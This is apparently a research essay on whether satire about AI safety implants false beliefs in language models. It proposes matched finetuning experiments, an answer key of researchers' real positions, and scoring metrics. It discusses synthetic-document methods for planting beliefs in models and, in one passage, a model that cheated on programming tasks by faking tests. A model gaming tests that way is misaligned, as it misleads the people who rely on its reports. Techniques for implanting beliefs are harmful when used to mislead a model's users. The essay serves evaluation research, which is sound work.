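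The results were similar when the training texts were conversations between a user and an assistant. A warning at the start of the user's question reduced belief in egregious claims slightly more than one at the start of the assistant's reply, and neither affected belief in the plausible ones.

An instruction to pretend worked much better. The researchers began each training conversation with a prompt that called the claims false and told the assistant that it "must pretend as if these facts are true". When they removed the prompt and asked ordinary questions, the model didn't believe the claims, whether plausible or not. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents prevented belief in egregious claims and lowered it on one of the harder tests, but didn't reliably stop the model from believing plausible claims.

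Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction gives the model a role to play, so training changes how it behaves in that role but not its ordinary answers. Another possibility is that the prompt already contained the claims, so the model could copy them and had little to learn. However, the longest warning also summarised the false claim and didn't stop the model from believing it, so copying is probably not the whole explanation.

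### What this could mean for satire

None of these experiments used satire, so the following is an inference. Most jokes about AI safety attribute an absurd belief to somebody, and a claim that somebody holds a belief can be plausible even when the belief is not. For example, the Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers purports to hire only people who believe AI will annihilate all humans in the next six months. A model has good reason to reject that prediction, but much less reason to reject the claim that an AI safety centre hires only people who believe it.

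On the scale Slocum and colleagues used, the absurd claim would probably count as egregious, and the claim about the centre's hiring as subtle or as a conceivable event. If so, a label might stop the model from believing the absurd claim but not from believing that researchers hold it. The model would then give sensible answers about AI but misleading ones about the people who study it. Its belief about researchers would sometimes be correct, because parodies also attribute real opinions to people. For example, some critics of superintelligence do appeal to Gödel's theorem.

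Real satire probably has a weaker effect. Slocum and colleagues found that documents worked best when they supported the claim directly and agreed with one another, whereas parodies exaggerate, contradict themselves and rarely repeat each other's inventions. A handful of jokes is also far fewer than 2,000 documents, and training data includes a great deal of sincere writing on the same subjects. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models resolve conflicts between claims partly by how often each one appears. Parody is therefore most likely to affect what a model believes about obscure people and invented organisations, because the training data contains little else about them.

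It is also unclear whether a model treats a satire label more like a warning or an instruction to pretend. The label "This article is satire" comments on the text, as the failed warnings did. But satire is a familiar genre in which writers say things they don't mean, so a model may already have learned to treat it as pretense.

The tester can at least estimate beforehand which claims are most at risk. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions and measured how much probability it put on the false answer before any further training. This explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was less informative. For a question with one parody answer and one true answer, the useful quantity is

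*p*(parody) / (*p*(parody) + *p*(true)).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.12 to the parody's account of researchers' views and 0.28 to the real account, the parody's score is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28) = 0.3. A parody claim that scores 0.3 is probably easier to implant than one that scores 0.01.

### Whether a model can learn to discount a source

Labels might work better if the model has learned what they predict. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with two random strings of letters. They replaced famous people's names with aliases, then trained a model on questions and answers about those people and on statements claiming to identify the person behind each alias. Statements that began with one string always agreed with the answers, while those that began with the other never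 did.

The researchers then trained the model on new statements, this time without any questions. It later made more use of those that began with the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically significant. It was larger in larger models and when the strings more reliably indicated which statements were true.

Slocum and colleagues, however, found that a source's apparent credibility hardly mattered. Replacing the invented experts and institutions in their documents with famous ones, or removing them, did not change what the model believed. The two results are compatible because a respectable name in a document is a much weaker clue than a string that was right every time.

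The Onion probably gives a model the kind of consistent evidence that Krasheninnikov and colleagues provided that a source is unreliable, since other pages contradict its articles or never mention the events in them. LessWrong, a forum of alignment researchers, doesn't provide this evidence because most of what appears there is sincere. A model that learned to discount unreliable sources could therefore still come to believe an April Fools' post on LessWrong.

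The wording of the label may also matter, but the evidence is thin. In a small experiment posted on a forum, a user found that a model mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false. Attributing the document to a well-known fiction author, or having a credible expert call it false, significantly reduced the model's belief in it. A commenter pointed out that the experiment used only one claim, so the model might have learned to disbelieve only that claim. The user agreed that this and differences in phrasing explained much of the result. Mentioning the claim's subject had a large effect, perhaps because it signaled what to look out for.

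More recent work shows that a model can learn to believe a claim under some conditions and not others. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the 2026 study in which each training document began with its fact inside a tag, tested the small model Qwen3-8B on facts it hadn't seen in training. On simple questions, belief in whatever the tag contained rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When a user pushed back, the belief was still weaker than the belief ordinary finetuning produces. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, most answers that followed the tag also cited it as their source, which suggests the model was obeying the tag more than believing it.

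Models trained only on the tagged documents tended to believe the facts even when the tag was absent. To tie the belief to the tag, the researchers added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant one. By analogy, a developer who wants a model to keep satire separate may need to label the satire and also train the model on unlabeled sincere texts and questions about the same subjects.

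The same study found that ordinary synthetic document finetuning on a false claim also made models worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. The researchers measured this by giving models the names and checking how much probability they put on "real". Finetuning with the tag preserved most of the ability. A model trained on parodies might similarly come to treat the fake alignment centre as real, or become less certain that real centres exist.

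### The missing experiment: four matched models

A direct test would train four copies of the same model on different documents and then ask them all the same questions.

| Model | Training documents | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Documents on an unrelated subject, such as gardening | How much the answers change because of further training of any kind |
| Sincere | Accurate, sincere writing about AI safety | Whether reading more about the field improves the answers |
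| Unlabelled satire | Parodies containing invented claims | Whether the model absorbs claims from satire |
| Labelled satire | The same parodies, each with a satire label | Whether the label prevents this |

The four sets should contain the same number of tokens and the same ordinary web pages, and every training setting should be the same. Otherwise, something other than satire might explain a difference between the models.

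The parodies need new claims, since the original model may have memorized famous jokes. The tester could invent 20 absurd statements, such as "a chatbot becomes dangerous once it has read its own terms of service", and write parodies that attribute each one to researchers. The tester then asks the models whether each statement is true and whether any researchers believe it. If the model trained on unlabelled satire learns it as a report of opinion, that model will still reject the statement about chatbots but will become more likely to say that researchers believe it.

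The parodies in one training run should contain only half of the claims, and those in the next run should contain the other half. A model that has learned from the parodies will mostly accept the claims it was trained on, while one that has become more gullible in general will also accept the claims left out.

With 10 claims per run and 10,000 parodies of each, a full set would contain 100,000 documents. At the cost per document Slocum and colleagues reported, generating them would take about $200, although good parodies may need a more expensive model. Smaller sets with 100, 500 and 2,000 parodies per claim would show whether a realistic amount of satire has any effect. Mixing the parodies with a much larger amount of sincere writing would also be useful, since a model would normally encounter them that way.

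Machine-written documents need checking for accidental clues. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their synthetic data. If every parody used that name, a model could learn to separate satire from sincere writing by the name alone. Højmark and Scheurer recommend listing names and phrases for the generator to avoid, and adding randomly generated names to its prompt.

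The label should be the same for every parody and shouldn't mention the claim. A label such as "satire: researchers do not really fear terms of service" would teach the model the correct answer directly, the problem that complicated the forum experiment. If the standard label fails, the tester can try putting it at the end, naming a known humorist as the author, or using conversations in which the assistant is told to pretend.

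As a check, a fifth model could be trained on serious-looking documents that assert the invented claims, as in ordinary synthetic document finetuning. If even this model doesn't believe the claims, the training was too weak to show anything about satire.

Each model also needs several training runs, because results can vary by chance. Suppose the tester trains the two satire models three times each, and every run without labels shows more belief than every run with them. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and 2 of them separate the runs this completely, one in each direction. If the labels had no effect, a split this complete would therefore happen 10% of the time. With four runs of each model, there are 70 ways and the chance falls to about 3%, so four runs is a sensible minimum.

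After training, the tester can put the questions to each model directly, set it tasks that depend on the answers, and argue with it, scoring the answers by how often they repeat invented claims and dismiss real positions. Suppose the models repeat the parodies' claims in these shares of their answers:

- neutral: 4%;
- sincere: 3%;
- unlabelled satire: 30%;
- labelled satire: 24%.

Satire would then have added 26 percentage points compared with the neutral model, and the label would have prevented 6 of them, or about 23%. If the model trained on labelled satire also classified real positions as jokes more often than the others did, the label would have made it more likely to treat any claim on the subject as a joke, without making it much better at spotting satire.

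Direct questions alone could miss an effect or exaggerate one. Højmark and Scheurer often found that a model could recall an implanted fact when asked but didn't use it in tasks. The opposite can also happen, as with the model that rejected the inverse cube law but still used it. One useful task would be writing a briefing on the main views in AI safety, with no hint in the prompt that any of them might be invented.

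The tester should also ask the trained models to label the parodies. Slocum and colleagues found that finetuned models rated documents about the claim implanted in them as more realistic than the original model did. For some plausible claims, the finetuned models even rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. Training on satire could therefore make a model worse at recognising that satire.

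The last step is to give all the models the same ordinary chatbot training and repeat the questions. Chatbot training normally follows training on web pages, so an effect that it removes would matter less to users.

### Whether writing about dangerous AI changes how models behave

Writing about AI risk might affect what a model does as well as what it believes about researchers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and had them choose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a model trained with most discussion of AI removed. Adding synthetic documents about AIs that behave badly raised the rate to 51%, and adding documents about AIs that behave well lowered it to 9%. On textbook questions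 that the synthetic documents didn't cover, the bad examples had no effect and the good ones still helped. After chatbot training, the model trained on the bad examples chose the harmful action less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tried the same documents on a larger model, similar to its o4-mini, and found the expected differences on the original questions. The documents made no significant difference on average in realistic tasks where the model acted as an agent. Synthetic documents may matter more in combination with later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents discussing a model's intended values changed what it learned from identical alignment training afterwards. These experiments didn't test satire separately, so they don't show that satire about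 dangerous AI makes models dangerous. Giving the four matched models the scenarios that Tice and colleagues used could help test this.

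## Writing the answer key: what AI safety researchers actually hold

To judge whether a model's answer is a caricature, a tester needs a record of what researchers actually believe. A tester working from memory might rely on the same jokes that were in the model's training data. Suppose a model answers that AI safety researchers expect AI to kill everyone. That is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, but it is badly wrong about the typical AI researcher in surveys.

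The key has to record how views are spread, because no single answer represents everyone. Kauk compared language models' answers with those of AI researchers, whose median risk estimate was 5%. A minority of the researchers gave much higher estimates, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A key that listed only "5%" would penalise a model for correctly reporting that some researchers say 50%. It would also reward a model that had only memorised the figure. Memorisation is a real possibility, because 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like.

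### What goes into an entry

For each position, the tester can record:

- the claim, in a sentence that its holders would accept;
- who holds it, whether a named person, an organisation or a share of a defined group;
- when they said it, when the tester last checked, and when they dropped it, if they did;
- the source, as close to the holder as possible;
- how confident the holders are, with any time limit or condition;
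- who disputes it;
- the usual caricature, and any truth in it.

The time limits and conditions attached to risk estimates are easy to leave out. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists three researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put it above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

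These estimates cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, and 70% over three years would be about 33% a year. The second estimate is 7 times the first as stated, but more than 30 times the first when both are converted to annual risk. Williams's figure is also conditional, so it is a forecast only if he expects the condition to hold.

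The entry should also include the reasons behind a claim, since a model can state the conclusion correctly but misstate the argument for it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of steps. In the chain it attributes to 12 speakers, very capable AI systems pursue goals that don't fit human welfare, seek resources and self-preservation along the way, and end up displacing humanity. Four speakers relied on a different chain, in which the gap in intelligence alone makes AI impossible to control. These counts cover only those speakers and don't measure how common the arguments are among researchers.

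### Surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which had asked mostly the same questions in 2016 and 2022. Severin Field ran a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, to look for the beliefs behind the disagreement.

| | Survey published in 2024 | Survey published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI venues | 1,090 people, mostly authors from one AI conference |
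| People who answered | 2,778 | 111 |
| Response rate | 15% | About 10% |
| Type of question | Probabilities and dates | Agreement with nine statements, from 1 to 5 |
| Headline result | Median 5% and mean 16.2% for extinction or similar | 77% agree that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

The 5% figure comes from a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the answer key shouldn't shorten the figure to a 5% chance of extinction. The question's wording made only a modest difference. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, each respondent saw one of three versions, and every version had a median of 5% or 10%.

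Most of the people invited didn't answer, so the results may be biased. AI Impacts paid respondents, and its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so people with a special interest in the subject didn't produce the result.

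People who consider the subject silly may still have declined to take part. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents, or 8.5% of everyone invited, declined because of their opinions. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, since (50 − 8.5) / 91.5 is roughly 0.45. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile was still 5% on one of its two types of extinction question. The median therefore looks fairly solid as a summary of opinion in late 2023, although it can't show that the real risk is 5%.

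Field's survey is better for showing which beliefs go together, but it includes very few safety researchers. They made up 9.3% of respondents, and most came from a single fellowship programme. Every average Field reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh, so the averages probably come from seven people. An answer key can use these averages to illustrate what some safety researchers believe, but not to represent the profession.

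Newer results are patchy. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its FAQ still described those results as forthcoming. The FAQ also mentions a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that was 53% larger but had a response rate of only 4%. An answer key that covered only extinction would miss other dangers, such as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Its experts saw a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

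Answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. People who choose to attend a talk on AI and extinction aren't typical, and people who post about it probably aren't either.

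### Statements, strategy pages and books

A signature on a joint statement shows that someone accepted its wording when they signed. In 2023, many senior researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, which said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who put the risk at 1% could have signed it, but MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) quotes it in support of a much stronger view, that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would lead to an unprecedented catastrophe.

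The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety reported that 50,000 people had signed, including top AI scientists, but nobody knows how many people saw the statement and declined. The accompanying text lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction, so we can't tell from a signature which of them motivated the signer.

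An organisation's own strategy page is the best source for its official position, as long as the page is published on the organisation's behalf. On its blog, MIRI marks some pieces as endorsed on its behalf by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, together with Soares and Yudkowsky. Others belong to a "Single Author Series" and aren't presented as the view of all of MIRI. The key should make the same distinction and include a dated copy of each page, because organisations revise them. MIRI published *The Problem* in December 2024 and was still editing it a year later.

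Books give the fullest reasoning and don't change after printing, but they represent only their authors' views. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that no single text unites the AI safety community. They respond instead to Yudkowsky and Soares's book because they see Yudkowsky as the community's central figure. That choice is sensible for an essay, but an answer key built the same way would attribute one man's views to thousands of people.

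### A full entry: "MIRI's strategy is to give up"

This caricature owes a lot to the joking title of the "Death With Dignity" post. A finished entry could read as follows.

- Position: Governments should halt the development of frontier AI worldwide until researchers have solved the alignment problem, and MIRI should spend its effort persuading them.
- Holder: MIRI as an organisation.
- Dates: MIRI dates its shift towards public communication to 2023. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI gave its objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development, and ranked policy, communications and technical governance above technical alignment research. It still held this position in December 2026.
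- Confidence: MIRI calls human extinction the "default outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI on the present course. It gives no percentage.
- Disputed by: Barnett and colleagues, who reject the argument for doom, and people who accept the danger but prefer a slower pace to a halt.
- Truth in the caricature: MIRI now says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that alignment is not on track to be solved in time.

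MIRI's activities since the 2024 strategy suggest that it has not given up. In December 2025, it was running its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025), and Bourgon had just testified to the Canadian House of Commons. By March 2026, its communications team had grown from 5 people to 13 (MIRI, 2026). MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a June newsletter, introduced a daily news service and mentioned six new papers by its governance researchers. This autumn, MIRI's updates page offered 1,000 free e-books "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and carried a post called "Meeting the moment", which cited calls from AI chief executives and over a thousand employees for a possible slowdown.

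MIRI did, however, give up on technical research as its main focus. MIRI (2025) tells donors that it had that focus from 2000 until about 2022, and its leaders had become pessimistic about the research by 2020. In 2024 it also parted with the team working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason. A commenter on the June newsletter from MIRI (2024) at first thought this was a really bad move. After talking to its members, the commenter decided that the team would be better off independent than inside an organisation that had no hope for its work.

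The key therefore needs to cover answers that are nearly right. "MIRI no longer expects technical research to solve alignment in time, so it campaigns for a halt" is accurate. "MIRI thinks that nothing can be done" is the caricature. "MIRI has stopped doing research" is nearly right but false, since its staff still study how a halt could work. For instance, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that would stop dangerous advances and keep today's safe AI applications available.

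### Six more positions and their caricatures

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that current AIs are helpful to most users most of the time. But they think training produces strange drives that lead to helpful behavior in ordinary conditions and not in unusual ones, much as evolution shaped people to have children and people then invented birth control. They cite a Claude model that often cheated on hard programming tasks by faking tests. Hatred plays no part in this argument, although pessimists are caricatured as believing that AI will turn evil and hate humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares are also less certain about the details than the caricature suggests, since they warn against assuming that lessons from today's models will transfer to superintelligence.

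Not everyone worried about AI wants to ban it forever, though they are often caricatured that way. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen want superintelligence to arrive more slowly, so that society has time to prepare. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that their plan would spread its development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. MIRI proposes a halt, but with a condition for ending it. Some of Field's respondents did choose the answer "We should never build AGI", but it is a mistake to attribute that view to Kokotajlo, Larsen or MIRI.

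Accounts that divide researchers into those who predict doom and those who dismiss the whole subject tend to leave out moderates. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so if they cover the same respondents, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Field also sorts experts into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent, but these are clusters of correlated beliefs, and many individuals don't fit neatly into either.

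Sceptics of extinction risk can still think AI is dangerous, although caricatures often show them believing it is harmless. One of Field's respondents thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another worried about slow damage to society through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Both were answering a question about the top misconception in this area, so they were rejecting a particular story about rogue AI and proposing a different danger. An entry for this group should state both the danger they believe in and the one they doubt.

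Field's results give only a little support to the common claim that sceptics haven't read the arguments. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Barnett and colleagues are a clear counterexample to the claim. In an essay on the website of the company Mechanize, they acknowledge that critics think their work will destroy the world, and they respond to the best-known book on the other side. As the essay's title indicates, they object that the book's predictions can't be tested. They have a commercial interest in the question, which the key can note without treating it as a refutation.

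Some people dismiss AI company researchers' warnings as marketing. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, before any of his shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about what staff believe. This is good evidence that both men are sincere, but weaker evidence about their colleagues, because "the people building AI" is Coxon's generalisation and no one has counted how many of them agree. Anthropic's position as a company needs a separate entry in the answer key. In a June 2026 blog post that MIRI quotes, the company supported giving the world a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier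 AI development.

### How a key goes wrong

Positions go out of date. MIRI's founders started it in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and changed course within a few years. A model that described this as MIRI's goal today would be repeating an outdated fact rather than a joke. If the key keeps old positions with their end dates, the tester can tell the two errors apart. Survey answers also go out of date. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. They answered before an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 2026, and many might answer differently now. The tester should recheck every entry shortly before running the test, and note which changes came after the model's training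 cutoff.

The key can also overrepresent a few famous people, because news outlets favor striking views. Tech Times' *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) reports that Soares doesn't pay into his retirement account because he thinks AI could end humanity within a decade. This belongs in the key as a real position that sounds like a parody, but only under Soares's name. An estimate of 70%, like Williams's, is at the top of the range that covers the middle 90% of answers in the AI Impacts survey. To guard against this problem, the tester can require a survey for any claim about "most researchers" and use quotations only to support claims about the people quoted.

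People also disagree about who belongs to the field. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, Field's safety researchers clearly disagreed, averaging 1.57 on the five-point scale. Academics and industry staff slightly agreed, averaging 3.27 and 3.57. Whether "experts" think the risks are overstated therefore depends on whether the word means safety researchers or AI researchers more broadly. Neither choice is neutral, because safety researchers know the arguments best, but people who find those arguments unconvincing are unlikely to take up the work. The key should give each group's figures separately, and the questions should name the group they ask about. If a question just says "experts", the key should accept an answer about either group, as long as the answer makes clear which one it means.

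Second-hand summaries can add errors. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's alignment lead admitted the company has no clear solution for aligning superintelligent systems. The OECD marks that summary as AI-generated, so a tester who relied on it would be grading one model against another's output. Even a paper's own abstract can mislead. Field's abstract says that only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well and at least 37% had heard of it. The Tech Times headline implies that Soares has just stopped his retirement contributions, but the line below it says he hasn't made any for ten years.

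## Scoring a model's answers about alignment research

Once the answer key is finished, the tester can question the model and compare its answers with the key. The test needs more than one kind of question, because a model that picks the right description from a list may still give career advice that assumes the caricature is accurate.

### Five kinds of question

| Task | Example | A good answer |
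|---|---|---|
| Name who holds a view | Who thinks governments should halt frontier AI development? | Names MIRI and its condition for ending the halt, without attributing the view to AI researchers in general |
| Choose between a position and a caricature | Which of these four statements describes MIRI's strategy? | Picks the campaign for a halt, not giving up |
| Explain a view so that its holders would accept it | Why do Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone? | Explains how training could produce strange drives, and doesn't bring in hatred of humanity |
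| Estimate the share who agree | Of every 100 people in Severin Field's survey, how many agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated? | Gives a number near 43 and notes that safety researchers mostly disagreed |
| Give advice | I'm a programmer. Should I leave my job to work on alignment? | Describes real options and disagreements, with no entry requirements from a parody |

In a multiple-choice question, the false options should match the true one in length and tone. *Introducing Deepgeek*, the spoof product launch, could supply an option about making users "feel aligned with the inevitability of their demise", but the tester would have to rewrite it in plain prose first. Other false options can include a position the organisation has dropped and someone else's view, so that a wrong answer hints at why the model made the mistake. In some questions, the strangest option should be the true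 one, such as Soares's decision not to save for retirement. Otherwise, a model could score well by always choosing the mildest option. The tester should also vary the order of the options. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier research that found language models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labels of the options.

Advice is the hardest to score because the key can't contain a correct recommendation. The tester can instead score the claims that the advice relies on. For example, a model might discourage the programmer by saying that even the experts have given up. That misrepresents the pessimists, many of whom want more people to work on the problem. One reader of the "Death With Dignity" post replied that it had helped convince them to try to solve alignment. The tester can also ask the same question about another field, such as pandemic prevention, to see whether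 the model discourages everyone who wants to change careers.

### Explanations that holders would accept

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test on Econlib (2011). In an ordinary Turing test, a machine passes if a judge can't reliably tell it from a human in conversation. In Caplan's version, people pass if they can state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as those who hold it. He suggested putting himself in a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal.

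A tester could likewise mix a model's explanation of an alignment researcher's view with explanations by five people who hold that view, then ask judges to pick out the model's. Judges who were only guessing would be right one time in six. But judges might recognise the model's explanation by its style alone, so a simpler method is to ask people who hold the view whether they would accept each explanation as a statement of it. Suppose they accept 80% of one another's explanations and 60% of the model's. The model then falls short by 20 percentage points, not 40, because they also reject 20% of one another's explanations.

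The judges need to know the view well. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), people chose between a person's real replies and a model's imitations of them. Five strangers chose the best imitations at least as often as the real replies, while seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. The samples are tiny, but the same problem would affect a test of alignment views, because a judge who knows alignment research only from jokes might prefer a caricature to a sincere answer.

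*against ideological turing test* (2014) objects that someone could pass the test and then claim not to understand the ideology at all. It also asks what it would mean to understand a logically incoherent view. These objections matter less here than they would for a test of understanding, because a user mainly needs an accurate account of what researchers think.

Good explanations of a position can also help test whether a model dismisses sincere views as jokes. In a comment on Econlib, David Friedman recalled defending Goldwater's positions to a friendly stranger at Harvard in 1964. The stranger, who had clearly never heard the arguments and had no immediate reply, finally asked whether Friedman was doing it as a joke. A model might make the same mistake with a persuasive argument for a position it rates as absurd. To check, the tester can show the model explanations written by people who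 hold such positions and ask whether the writers mean them.

### Four measures

The tester can score the answers with four measures:

- uptake rate: the share of answers that state a parody's claim as a real position or fact;
- dismissal rate: the share of answers that treat a real position or event as a joke or an invention;
- attribution accuracy: of the people and groups that the model names as holders of a view, the share who do hold it;
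- distance: how far the model's estimate of the spread of opinion is from the spread in a survey.

The uptake rate should cover only questions about claims from parodies, and the dismissal rate only questions about real positions and events. An answer counts as uptake if it says researchers "reportedly" believe a parody's claim, but not if it repeats the claim and identifies it as satire.

The tester should count refusals separately. If a model repeats the parody in 12 of 200 responses and refuses to answer in 100 of them, its uptake rate is 6% overall but 12% with refusals excluded. Both figures are useful, since the first measures how often users get the wrong answer and the second measures how reliable the model is when it doesn't refuse.

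A model can get perfect attribution accuracy by naming only the most famous holder of each view. To catch this, the tester can also record the share of holders in the answer key that the model names. If the key lists eight holders and the model names five people, four of them correctly, its accuracy is 80% but it has found only half of the holders.

A single score would hide the trade-off between uptake and dismissal, since a model can avoid uptake entirely by calling every unusual claim a joke.

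### Measuring the distance between opinions

The usual measure of distance comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They used the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Moving everyone by one step on the scale gives a distance of 1. For a question with *n* ordered options, dividing by *n* − 1 puts the result between 0 and 1:

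*D* = (|*F*₁ − *G*₁| + |*F*₂ − *G*₂| + … + |*F*ₙ₋₁ − *G*ₙ₋₁|) / (*n* − 1)

Here *F*ₖ is the share of survey respondents who chose one of the first *k* options, and *G*ₖ is the same share according to the model.

The order of the options matters. Suppose everyone in a survey chooses the first of four options, "a great deal". One model predicts that everyone chooses the second, "a fair amount", and another predicts that everyone chooses the last, "not at all". The formula gives 1/3 for the first model and 1 for the second. Total variation distance gives both models the worst possible score, because it only measures how much of the two distributions fails to overlap. When the options have no order, as in a list of organisations, the tester needs a different measure. For such options, *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Jensen-Shannon distance,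 which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

In this invented example, respondents rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5. The model predicts that everyone will answer 3.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 25% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| Model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Survey, running total | 25% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| Model, running total | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
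| Gap | 25 | 40 | 40 | 25 | 0 |

The distance is (0.25 + 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.25) / 4, or about 0.33. The model missed that half of the respondents hold one of the two extreme positions. A tester who compared only averages would find no error, because the average answer is 3 in both rows.

Kauk's comparison shows the same problem with estimates of extinction risk. The median estimates from models and researchers were close, but the researchers' estimates varied far more.

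A low distance doesn't always mean that the model has learned much about what researchers think. In the invented example, a model that assigned 20% to every answer would have a distance of only 0.025, because opinion is spread quite evenly. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports a real case. Of 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey, Mongolia had the second-closest match to OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct's stated opinions, because Mongolian opinion was spread almost evenly across the answers. The tester should therefore report the distance that an even spread would get on each question, and include some questions on which researchers strongly favor one side.

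The tester can obtain the model's distribution in several ways:

- read the probabilities that the model assigns to the options;
- ask the question many times and count the answers;
- ask the model to state what percentage of people would choose each option.

*Speak vs. Know* reports that the percentages a model states tend to match human surveys better than its own probabilities, which concentrate on one or two options. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) frames the task as predicting the answers of a panel of 100 respondents, which is also a clear way to word the question. Stated percentages are the best test of the model's knowledge of the field, but few users ask for percentages, so repeated answers are a better guide to what users will read.

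Field's survey may be too small for a precise comparison, since it seems to include only seven safety researchers. If seven people were drawn at random from a population with the opinions in the table, even a model that matched the population's opinions exactly would be about 0.14 away from their answers on average. With 111 people, the average distance would fall to about 0.04.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates this uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws a new sample of the same size from the respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculates the distance. It does this 1,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Bootstrapping can't correct for a biased sample.

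### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester writes 200 questions about claims from parodies and asks a search assistant each one twice, once with no satire in the search results and once with a satirical page among them. The assistant repeats the parody's claim in 12 answers (6%) when the results contain no satire and in 31 (15.5%) when they do, a difference of 9.5 percentage points.

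If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.155 × 0.845 / 200) ≈ 0.031.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3.5 to 15.5 points. Satire probably increases uptake, but the effect could be small or quite large.

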